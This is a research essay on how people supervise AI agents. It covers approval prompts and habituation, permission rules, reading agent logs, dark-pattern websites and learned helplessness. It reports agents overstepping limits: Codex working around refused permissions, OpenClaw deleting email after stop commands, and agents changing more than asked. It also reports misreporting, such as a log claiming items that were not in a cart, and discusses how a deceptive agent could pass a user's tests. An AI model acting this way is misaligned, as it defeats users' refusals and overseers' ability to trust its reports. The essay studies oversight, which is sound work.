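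Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators and memorise the first steps, yet flight 302's crew missed several of them. Most people who use an agent have had no training, so they are probably worse at working out which part has failed, and having to choose between several kinds of stop may delay them. However, no checklist tells them to ignore finer controls such as ChatGPT's edit button, whereas Lemme's critics could point to a written procedure that ruled out the single switch.

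Software has no direct equivalent to having to pull 94 pounds. An agent's speed doesn't make each mistake harder to fix by hand, but the whole repair can take longer because a fast agent may have taken 200 wrong actions before the user stopped it. One person who objected to the MAX's manual trim told the FAA that the wheel takes 15 turns to move the tail by one degree. Reversing 200 actions one at a time is a comparable problem, though the user usually has more than three minutes to do it.

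## How well do people decide when they can only approve or refuse?

Asking for approval before each action should let people catch mistakes before they take effect. In a survey by the researchers Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter, pilots strongly preferred this arrangement, called management by consent, in which the automation acts only with their approval. But when Olson and Sarter tested pilots working this way, the pilots often agreed to things they should have refused.

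### Pilots and proposed descents

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. Air traffic control sent instructions, called clearances, and the pilots decided whether to let the automation carry them out. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made them refuse or step in.

The conflicts were of the two kinds that *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. For example, the crew may be cleared to descend to an altitude above their current one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or something different.

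Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure. They did worse on implementation conflicts than on goal conflicts, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001) gives an example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the descent, because a new runway often means approaching from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to those restrictions, but pilots often don't notice that the computer has deleted them.

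Pilots miss changes they didn't ask for because they mostly look for the result they expect. A pilot who asked for a new runway checks the runway, which can reveal that the automation did too little, but not that it also did something else. A display could still draw attention to the extra change, but cockpit displays often did this badly. Olson describes a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that revealed an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Time pressure makes this worse, because people in a hurry use less of the available information and tend to stick to one strategy.

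Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation were also associated with poor detection. The link with low trust in the automation is surprising, since one might expect distrustful pilots to check more.

These trained professionals flew only eight descents, so fatigue from repeated prompts probably doesn't explain their mistakes. They had trouble knowing what they were agreeing to. People who supervise AI agents have the same trouble, and they may also face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

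### Developers and permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts, and takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But people have many more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a routine command, so the two rates don't necessarily reflect different levels of attention.

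A better test is to plant a command that everyone should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the prompts with that check as the default for most individual and team subscribers.

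The experiment supported a change that Anthropic was about to make, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated prompt, would produce this pattern. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. People who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may have been more likely to see the command late, which could explain part of the drop.

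For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring." Another, who read each request, called doing so exhausting.

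About 77% of the developers also said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is a sensible way to cope with too many prompts, as long as dangerous actions are easy to recognize.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be reasonable, so these percentages aren't error rates.

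Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for at least one kind of action, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of any problems. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

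### Habituation or earned trust?

Approving more over time isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who has checked 200 pieces of an agent's work and found few problems has good reason to check the next one less closely. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this earned trust from habituation using public records of code review. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half.

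Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation. The table sets their main evidence beside both explanations.

| Finding | If reviewers were habituated | If agents had earned their trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approval tracked a reviewer's experience more than the date | Each review dulls attention a little | Each review adds evidence about the agent |
| Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June | Reviewers stop reading agents' code in particular | Reviewers learn that agents' code in particular has improved |
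| Comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79 | Reviewers inspect less | Reviewers find fewer faults |
| The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours | Reviewers have a backlog and rush through it | Reviewers leave the safest changes until last |

The comparison with human-written code rules out the possibility that reviewers were becoming more lenient about everything. But either habituation or earned trust could explain each finding in the table. Yu and colleagues rely most on the comments, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. However, a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say about it, whether or not they read it carefully.

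The statistics can't cleanly separate the effect of experience from that of the date either, because each reviewer gained experience as time passed, and half the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer. The agents were also updated during those months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Their study shows that people approved more and commented less, but it doesn't establish why. To find out, researchers would have to plant equally serious faults in the code for early and late reviews, much as Anthropic did with commands.

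Code reviewers, unlike users of a permission prompt, can also ask for changes. They did this less as they gained experience, with requests for changes falling from 11.2% of reviews in the first tenth of their experience to 5.6% in the last. Whatever the reason, approvals became more common even though reviewers had a third option.

### What a prompt shows

Even a user who reads every prompt can decide well only if the prompt contains the relevant information. Suppose an agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`. This command runs a file called setup.py, a common name for a script that installs software. But the file could also delete a folder or send the user's passwords to a stranger, and the prompt would look the same. To know what the command will do, the user has to read the file and any other files it runs.

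Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give this command as an example of an uninformative prompt. They analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including deletions, leaks and security flaws that had not yet caused harm. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information. Some reports involved both. In most of the 105, the user had no prompt to review, rather than misjudging one. The reports include only what people chose to publish, so they don't show how often approval fails. Zhong and colleagues think the two problems are connected, because people who get many uninformative prompts tend to turn prompts off.

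Some users turn off prompts for one type of command at a time. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were very broad, such as one that allows every Python command, including `python3 setup.py`. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because people may have clicked "allow" out of tiredness or to meet a deadline.

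Like the pilots, people who use agents also seem to have trouble with automation that does more than expected. Researchers call it overreach when an agent goes beyond the task it was given. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared approvals with standing rules in an experiment and found that people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. The permission covered every change, so the developer could not have caught the problem from a prompt about access alone.

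A more useful prompt would show what an action will change, and Wu and colleagues found some support for this. Developers who inspected diffs, which show a file's old and new versions together, were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and reading secret files, without close review. But these developers may be more careful in general.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that lets the user judge a command's effects after it runs. It holds back changes to the user's real files and shows the agent and the user which files would change. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so only the user's final review could catch them. YoloFS still has to ask before an agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a password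 leak. But it asks about the file rather than the command, so a user who would have approved `python3 setup.py` can still refuse when the script tries to read a secret key.

### Watching instead of approving

People can also supervise an agent without approving each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

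Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, with new users checking each action before it happens and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this interpretation, since people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more. Automatic approval also removes the prompt where users could have refused, so some interruptions probably replace refusals.

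The increase is still modest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and they left 91% of turns uninterrupted. The averages may also combine users who watch closely after turning on automatic approval with users who don't watch at all. People who stay with Claude Code for hundreds of sessions may differ from those who try it and leave, and they may give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

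The surveys suggest that some users actively supervise agents and others do not. Among the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 40% said they let agents run with little monitoring. One interviewee just hoped for the best. Another, with three hours until a deadline, tested the result and shipped it without reading anything. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that developers may be moving their attention from approvals to monitoring, but they leave this for others to test.

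Interrupting has a clear advantage over approving for those who do watch, because they can say what is wrong and let the agent continue. The most common reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A permission prompt lets developers allow or refuse one action, but they more often object to the direction of the work.

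Watching has its own weakness, which Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call the dilemma of management by exception. They studied plans to let aircraft choose their own routes while air traffic controllers step in only when there is a problem. A controller who steps in early has little evidence of a problem, but one who waits may have too little time to fix it. Users of an AI travel agent face a smaller version of this dilemma. If the agent opens a hotel page for Thursday instead of Friday, it may only be comparing prices, and by the time the user can tell, it may have made the booking. Approval at least lets the user decide before the agent acts. Watching also doesn't help users catch a silent defect, an error that no failed check or warning reveals.

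### What a refusal tells the agent

Suppose the agent planning the trip to Portugal asks permission to book the Porto hotel from Thursday, and the user refuses. The user may object to the night, the price or the neighbourhood, or may have decided to stay with a friend. Refusing is the right decision in each case, but if the user can only click "no", the agent has to guess what to change. If the user objected to the night and the agent proposes a cheaper hotel, again from Thursday, the user has to refuse again.

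After a user refuses a request, a coding agent may find another way to do the same thing without asking. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer concluded that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do." Salerno and colleagues are more cautious, because the user may want the agent to look for another route after a refusal. But the developer couldn't tell whether their reason for refusing also applied to the new route.

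File deletion shows why the reason for a refusal matters. A user might refuse to let an agent run `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but Zhong and colleagues list several other ways to delete the same file, including `unlink`, `find -delete` and a line of Python. One of these may be acceptable if the user only thought `rm` was too blunt a tool, but all of them defeat the purpose of the refusal if the user wanted to keep the file.

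Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a user could say "don't do anything that needs my password" instead of only refusing access to the file that contains it. Users can usually type such an instruction after refusing, but typing takes more effort than clicking, and people already tired of prompts may not bother. A third option in the prompt itself, which some Magentic-UI users wanted, would make this easier.

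Anthropic's automated check gives the agent more information than a click to approve or refuse does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the check blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way rather than evade the block. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and involve the user. This limits how long the agent can keep trying alternatives, though it can still misunderstand the reason for a block.

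Pilots have a similar problem after they decide to overrule the automation. Olson cites a study in which more than three-quarters of the difficulties pilots reported with overriding automated systems involved reprogramming them rather than taking manual control. These pilots usually found it harder to get the system to do something else than to reject what it was doing.

YoloFS can block access to a file the user wants to protect, whichever command the agent tries, so the agent doesn't have to work out why the file is protected. But the user can't use such a rule to tell a travel agent to keep the hotel and start the booking on Friday.

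## Do finer controls help users notice that an agent is misbehaving?

People who change one step of an agent's plan have to look at that step first. To move the Porto hotel from Thursday to Friday, the traveller has to find step six, and will probably see the train and the river tour on either side of it. The change also tests the agent. If the traveller asks only to move the hotel and the revised plan adds travel insurance, the traveller learns that the agent doesn't keep to its instructions. Users who can only accept or refuse the whole trip have less reason to read the steps, and they never see how the agent handles a correction. If this argument is right, removing fine-grained controls makes misbehaviour harder to notice as well as harder to fix.

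How much a user learns from requesting a small change depends on how differently reliable and overreaching agents handle it. Suppose, for illustration, that a reliable agent makes the change without touching anything else 95% of the time, and an overreaching agent does so 60% of the time. The overreaching agent is then eight times as likely to botch the change (40% against 5%). A user who initially saw a 10% chance that their agent overreaches should raise that estimate to about 47% after one botched change, or lower it to about 7% after one clean change.

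An accept-or-abort interface still gives users some information, because they can see how the agent responds to a refusal or a stop command. The developer who refused Codex several permissions concluded from what happened next that the agent was working around the refusals. When the OpenClaw agent kept deleting email after repeated stop commands, its user learned that it didn't obey them.

Editing can also narrow a user's attention. The pilots who checked that they had the new runway often overlooked the altitude restrictions the computer had deleted. A traveller editing step six may likewise check only that step.

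### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice an agent's errors when they have plenty of control over its work. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and ask the agent about it. To finish a task, they had to pass an automatic check, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in the other two.

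Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more between the two cases, averaging 4.1 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed.

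In 65 of the 71 tasks, users did something beyond the required check, but often it could not have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
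|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

Having the controls was therefore not enough. Anyone in the billing task could have tested a refund, but they had to think of refunds first.

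Every participant had the same controls, so the study can't show what removing them would do. Participants fixed nearly all the defects they caught after a targeted check, which suggests that people who couldn't make such checks would catch fewer. But a product can let users test an agent's work and ask questions about it without letting them edit it, and users who can't run the code can still read it. We don't know how many of those 26 defects people would have found by reading alone.

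Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the code after they found the defect, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have helped the others catch it. When participants succeeded, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%). Typing speed and the amount of cursor movement made no difference. This counts against a simple version of the argument for fine-grained controls, that people who intervene more also notice more. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user described long exchanges with an AI system in which they mostly said "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this", and paid no attention to what the system was doing.

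Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which had no detectable effect. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part.

Seeing the agent fail didn't make participants more suspicious overall, or at least didn't help them catch silent defects. They caught 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after. The timing may matter. When the silent defect was in the next task after the failure, participants fixed 12 of 24, but when one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. A single success may be enough to restore people's trust. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and some defects were far harder to spot than others, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

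Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before they saw how their first three solutions had turned out, and 18 of 35 afterward. More of their checks were relevant to the task, though they didn't check more often. One participant, who had failed a task that seemed to have gone well, started to think "there might be a trap in the questions." Practice may explain part of the improvement. People at work rarely get a report on the errors they let through, so they may not improve in the same way.

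### Reading an agent's record

When an agent compares prices or fills in forms, the user often has no code to run and must judge the work from a record of what the agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used Magentic-UI to study this in three groups of 12 people.

One group of users, apparently the same people who took part in the Magentic-UI trial, could steer the agent throughout, but 10 of their 12 attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended with the wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three users noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but didn't intervene, deciding, "I'm just gonna trust it."

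The log can also be wrong. In the pizza task, one user read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart had only two of them.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried different ways of summarizing a finished run. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with its own questions, which may explain some of the gap. But participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart itself contributed, because they often accepted a wrong answer when the agent's process looked reasonable. Reading a plan step by step, as users must to edit it, can therefore reassure them even when the agent is wrong.

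A controlled experiment with 12 new people compared Magentic-UI's ordinary record with an improved one, which linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Neither version let people steer the agent. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the ordinary record and 37 of 48 (77%) with the improved one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, and that the difference came from two correct answers they rejected with the ordinary record.

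With the improved record, people took 230 seconds on average to catch an error instead of 271. But when they missed one, they were more confident in their mistake, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Participants still missed almost half the errors, even though they had an easier job than most users, because the researchers asked them outright whether each answer was correct and let them look things up on the web.

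### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Of these experiments, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing an accept-or-abort interface. The researchers built 16 imitation websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. To supervise, they watched a recording of the agent's work, which they could pause. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. The paper's introduction mentions overriding the agent, but participants could not change what it did.

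Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the websites, equally often on four and less often on two. (The paper's text reports an improvement on 14, which its table contradicts.) The biggest improvement was on the website with the pre-ticked box, where 80% of supervisors avoided giving consent, compared with 33% of people working alone.

Yet the supervisors noticed less. When supervising, 66% said they had noticed no manipulation, compared with 59% when working alone. They avoided many of the traps without having to know what the trap was, because they skipped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

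Operator's own behavior probably explains some of this success. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask for confirmation at the other five. Those five included the pre-ticked box, but also a website that made registration look compulsory, where people did worse as supervisors. Only about 11 people saw each website in each condition, so one or two people could account for many of the smaller differences.

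Simply refusing thus protected people fairly well against manipulations they hadn't recognized, which favours accept-or-abort interfaces. But the participants lost nothing by skipping a purchase. Someone who needs the product would be slower to give it up, and might prefer to untick the box and carry on. Tang and colleagues compared supervising with working alone, so their results don't show whether supervisors who could untick the box would have been more likely to notice it.

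### Claude Code's hidden file names

A product can also keep its controls but hide the information people need to decide when to use them. Early in 2026, version 2.1.20 of Claude Code stopped naming the files that the agent read and showed lines such as "Read 4 files" instead. Developers could still press Escape to interrupt and redirect the agent, but they objected that they could no longer tell when they needed to.

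In a February discussion on Hacker News with Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, several users explained how seeing the names of the files Claude read helped them check and redirect it. A chief technology officer wrote that files with "payment" in their names might belong to a different part of the business from the one that needed work, and that seeing the names in the first three seconds was enough to confirm that the agent was looking in the right place. Another developer had used the names to decide when to interrupt and supply more context. A third asked how knowing only that Claude had read two files could "help me redirect the model."

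Cherny said the display was shortened because agents now did too much for a terminal window to show. When Claude Code first came out, it could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, sometimes days, and users complained that the output was overwhelming. Anthropic's staff had tried the shorter display for over a month, and according to Cherny most users preferred it. But he admitted that it had "missed the mark" for some, and thought it was too early to hide everything.

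Anthropic responded by changing "verbose mode", an existing setting for detailed output, so that it showed file names but required a keyboard shortcut to see most other details. This confused developers who remembered verbose mode as producing large amounts of text. Later in the discussion with bcherny, one user explained to another that since version 2.1.39 the setting had shown only the files read, the search patterns and a count of the text processed. Others still wanted to see the file names without having to change a setting.

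Users soon got part of what they wanted. According to Claude Code's changelog (Anthropic, 2026), an update on 17 February added the current file or search pattern below the summary line while the agent was working on it. That helps someone who watches the first few seconds, but not someone who returns later to check what the agent has read. On 20 March, however, Anthropic shortened the display of searches in connected outside services to a single line naming the service. Around 1 April, it also stopped producing summaries of the model's thinking by default in interactive sessions, although users could turn them back on.

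One developer in the February discussion said the model would often write in its thinking that it needed to look for several things to understand a problem, and then not look for them. The developer had relied on seeing the thinking to catch this. With the thinking hidden, the developer wrote, "I have lost this avenue for intervention."

In a July 2026 interview with the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's Cat Wu recalled having to monitor every little thing the first version of Claude Code did. She said she often refused its requests and asked whether it had checked a particular file.

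The Magentic-UI studies partly support Anthropic, because people found long records tiring and missed errors in them. But a good summary has to keep the details that reveal a problem, and a count of files leaves them out. Developers who see only a count may not learn that the agent has gone to the wrong part of the code until it has finished, when fixing the problem takes more work. The complaints show how some developers used the file names, but not how many errors they caught that way or how many more they missed once the names had gone.

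### Mistakes, overreach and deception

This evidence is mostly about mistakes, in which an agent tries to do the task and gets it wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues planted bugs, and Magentic-UI users dealt with wrong prices and incomplete searches. The developers who wanted Claude Code's file names back mostly wanted to catch an agent that was looking in the wrong place.

The experiments cover overreach much less. The closest examples are the ones with manipulative websites, where an agent that agrees to share its user's data does something the user never asked for, although the website steered it into doing so. Seeing file names could also help users spot overreach, for instance if an agent that is supposed to fix a billing page opens a file of passwords, but none of the experiments tested this.

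They also did not involve an agent that deliberately deceives its user, for example by hiding an action or giving a false reason for it. The argument that a small change reveals how an agent behaves is weakest for such an agent, because it would make the change exactly as asked to avoid suspicion. If it did so 95% of the time, like the reliable agent in the earlier example, the user would learn nothing from either result. A user who took a correct change as a sign of honesty would be worse off than one who had never run the test.

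Comparing what an agent says with what it does is more promising, and the developer who read the model's thinking was already doing this. It works only if the user has a reliable record of the agent's actions. The pizza log wasn't reliable, though nobody suggests the agent was trying to deceive anyone.

None of these three research projects removed a fine-grained control and measured how many problems people then noticed. The MUSE experiment came closer, since only some participants had repair tools, but the warnings alerted them to many of the problems.

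A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly divide users of the same agent into two groups, show both the same record of its work, and let only one group edit the work and redirect the agent. Both groups would need a button for reporting anything that looked wrong. Otherwise, researchers would mistake an inability to fix errors for a failure to see them. The agent should make mistakes in some runs, overreach in others, and do everything correctly in the rest, so that researchers can distinguish users who notice problems from those who report every run.

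## Do users stop trying, or lose the ability to step in?

Users who notice an agent's mistake still have to try to fix it. In the experiment with silent defects, participants recognized four of the bugs and then left them in the code. Learned helplessness might be one reason. A traveller who asks five times for a different hotel night and gets the same Thursday booking each time may stop asking. If the cause is learned helplessness, the traveller will still not ask after the agent has improved, and will ignore an edit button if the company adds one.

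### From dogs to students

The idea comes from an experiment in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967). Eight dogs in harnesses each received 64 electric shocks, which they could end by pressing a panel with their heads. Eight other dogs received shocks of the same length, but their panels did nothing, and they typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. A third group of eight received no shocks at this stage. A day later, each dog went into a box divided by a barrier. The lights went out ten seconds before a shock came through the floor, and the dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping the barrier.

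Six of the eight dogs with useless panels failed to escape on at least nine of their ten trials. Only one of the untreated dogs did as badly, and none of the dogs whose panels had worked.

Psychologists call this a yoked design, because the first group's behaviour determines what happens to the second. It separates the effect of the shocks from the effect of having no control over them. If pain or exhaustion had made the dogs passive, the dogs with working panels should have become passive too. The matching was slightly inexact, because the shock each yoked dog received on a given trial lasted as long as the first group's average for that trial. Later experiments with rats paired the animals one to one.

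In a second experiment, dogs that had learned to jump the barrier before going into the harness did not become passive afterwards. While in the harness, they also pressed the panels, which did nothing, more than dogs that had not learned to jump first. Their earlier success seemed to protect them, an effect Seligman and Maier called immunization.

How long helplessness lasts is less clear. In earlier work, the effect disappeared if 48 hours passed between the harness and the box. But when Seligman and Maier put the six passive dogs back in the box a week after their first attempt, five still failed every time, perhaps because they had already failed in the box itself. *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968) found that passive dogs recovered after the experimenters repeatedly forced them to make the movement that ended the shock.

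In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) tried the procedure on 96 psychology students, using a loud tone instead of shocks. Recorded instructions told two groups that they could do something to stop the tone. Pressing a button stopped it for one group but not for the other, and a third group skipped this stage. All three groups then moved to a different device, where sliding a knob to the correct side ended the tone. Students who had used the button that didn't work failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those with the working button and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage.

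Unlike Seligman and Maier, Hiroto did not give both groups the same exposure. Students with the dead button heard five seconds of noise each time, while the others stopped it after 1.4 seconds on average. The extra noise might explain part of the result, although both groups rated it about equally unpleasant. Hiroto also told half the students that the second task was a guessing game and the other half that it depended on skill. Those who expected a guessing game responded more slowly, but they did not fail to stop the noise more often.

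Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that unsolvable problems could have a similar effect to inescapable noise. Students who had worked on unsolvable problems were later worse at escaping noise, and students who had heard inescapable noise were later worse at solving anagrams. Unsolvable problems are a closer match than noise for software that won't do what its user wants, since neither physically hurts anyone.

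### Passivity as the default

Seligman and Maier explained their results with two probabilities: the chance of an outcome if the animal acts, and the chance of the same outcome if it doesn't. An animal has control when the two differ. The researchers thought the yoked dogs had learned that the two were equal and expected this to be true in the box as well.

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed this explanation. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, set out the new theory and the experiments behind it, most of them on rats that could stop a shock by turning a wheel. They now think prolonged bad experiences make animals passive by default, without having to learn it, through a group of cells in the brainstem. When an animal learns that it has control, part of its prefrontal cortex suppresses this response.

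The main evidence comes from switching that part of the cortex on and off. When researchers silenced it, rats still learned to turn the wheel and stop the shocks, but afterwards they were as passive as rats without a working wheel. When researchers activated it during shocks that the rats couldn't stop, the rats later escaped normally. The benefits of control can also last much longer than helplessness does. In one experiment, adolescent rats that could stop shocks were still protected as adults, 56 days later. In another, rats that had controlled their shocks competed harder for a warm spot on a cold floor than rats that had never been shocked.

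Under the original theory, users learn that correcting an agent is useless when their corrections repeatedly fail, so a user who never tries doesn't learn this. The revised theory gives more weight to whether a user's corrections have ever succeeded. The users most at risk would then be newcomers who have only used an interface that lets them accept or abort. Both versions predict that someone with years of successful edits will keep trying for a while after a company removes the edit button. The revised theory also suggests giving new users some early corrections that visibly work, rather than only protecting them from controls that fail.

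Losing control may also feel different from never having had it. In *The effects of control over high intensity noise on plasma cortisol levels*, Hanson, Larson and Snowdon (1976) found high levels of a stress hormone both in monkeys that had lost control over a loud noise and in monkeys that had never had it. But the monkeys that had lost control became more aggressive, while those that had never had it spent less time in contact with others. The angry complaints about ChatGPT look more like the first reaction, because people who ask a company to bring back a control have not stopped trying.

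Findings in rats are weak evidence about software users, however. The revised theory is about prolonged, unpleasant stress, which one wrongly booked hotel night doesn't cause. Control doesn't always help, either. Being able to stop the shocks didn't protect female rats, apparently because they turned the wheel out of habit. When researchers blocked the habit, control protected them too. If people work the same way, which nobody has established, clicking "allow" out of habit would teach users little about having control.

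### A stop button that few people pressed

People may benefit from a control even if they never use it, unlike the dogs and rats, which had to use theirs. In *Making Your World More Livable*, Singer and Glass describe an experiment in which two groups worked while hearing the same loud noise. One group could press a button to stop the noise if it bothered them too much. Most never pressed it, so they heard about as much noise as the other group, but they showed almost none of its after-effects. People without the button later made more mistakes in reading and arithmetic, tolerated frustration less and were less willing to do favours.

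This is the best reason to expect an abort button alone to protect AI users from helplessness. Someone watching an agent book a trip may feel in charge without ever clicking the button, because they know one click will stop it. But the user has to believe that the button works, and the OpenClaw user whose agent ignored her stop commands would have good reason to doubt that the next one would work.

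A stop button gives people all the control they want over a noise, because they only want silence. But when a traveller wants a hotel from Friday, stopping the agent prevents further bookings without making the right one any more likely. The button may therefore prevent the stress of watching an agent run out of control without changing the belief that corrections are pointless. Singer and Glass also measured how people coped with other tasks afterwards, not whether they kept using controls.

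Another of their examples suggests that finer choices matter too. Swedish researchers found that people who boarded a commuter train at its first stop and travelled for an hour and 40 minutes were less stressed than people who boarded midway and travelled for 50 minutes. Singer and Glass attribute this to the freedom to choose a seat, arrange coats and parcels, and sit with friends. Passengers in both groups could get off the train, so being able to leave can't explain the difference. But the researchers didn't assign passengers to stations at random, so people who live near the first stop may differ in other ways.

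Collins, Baum and Singer tested partial control directly in *Aftereffects Associated with One or Two Stressors*. People did mental arithmetic while a loud noise and a flashing light came on together. Some could stop both by pressing a sequence of keys, some could stop only the noise, and some could stop neither.

| What people could stop | Errors found in later proofreading | Time spent on a later puzzle |
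|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | 67 seconds |
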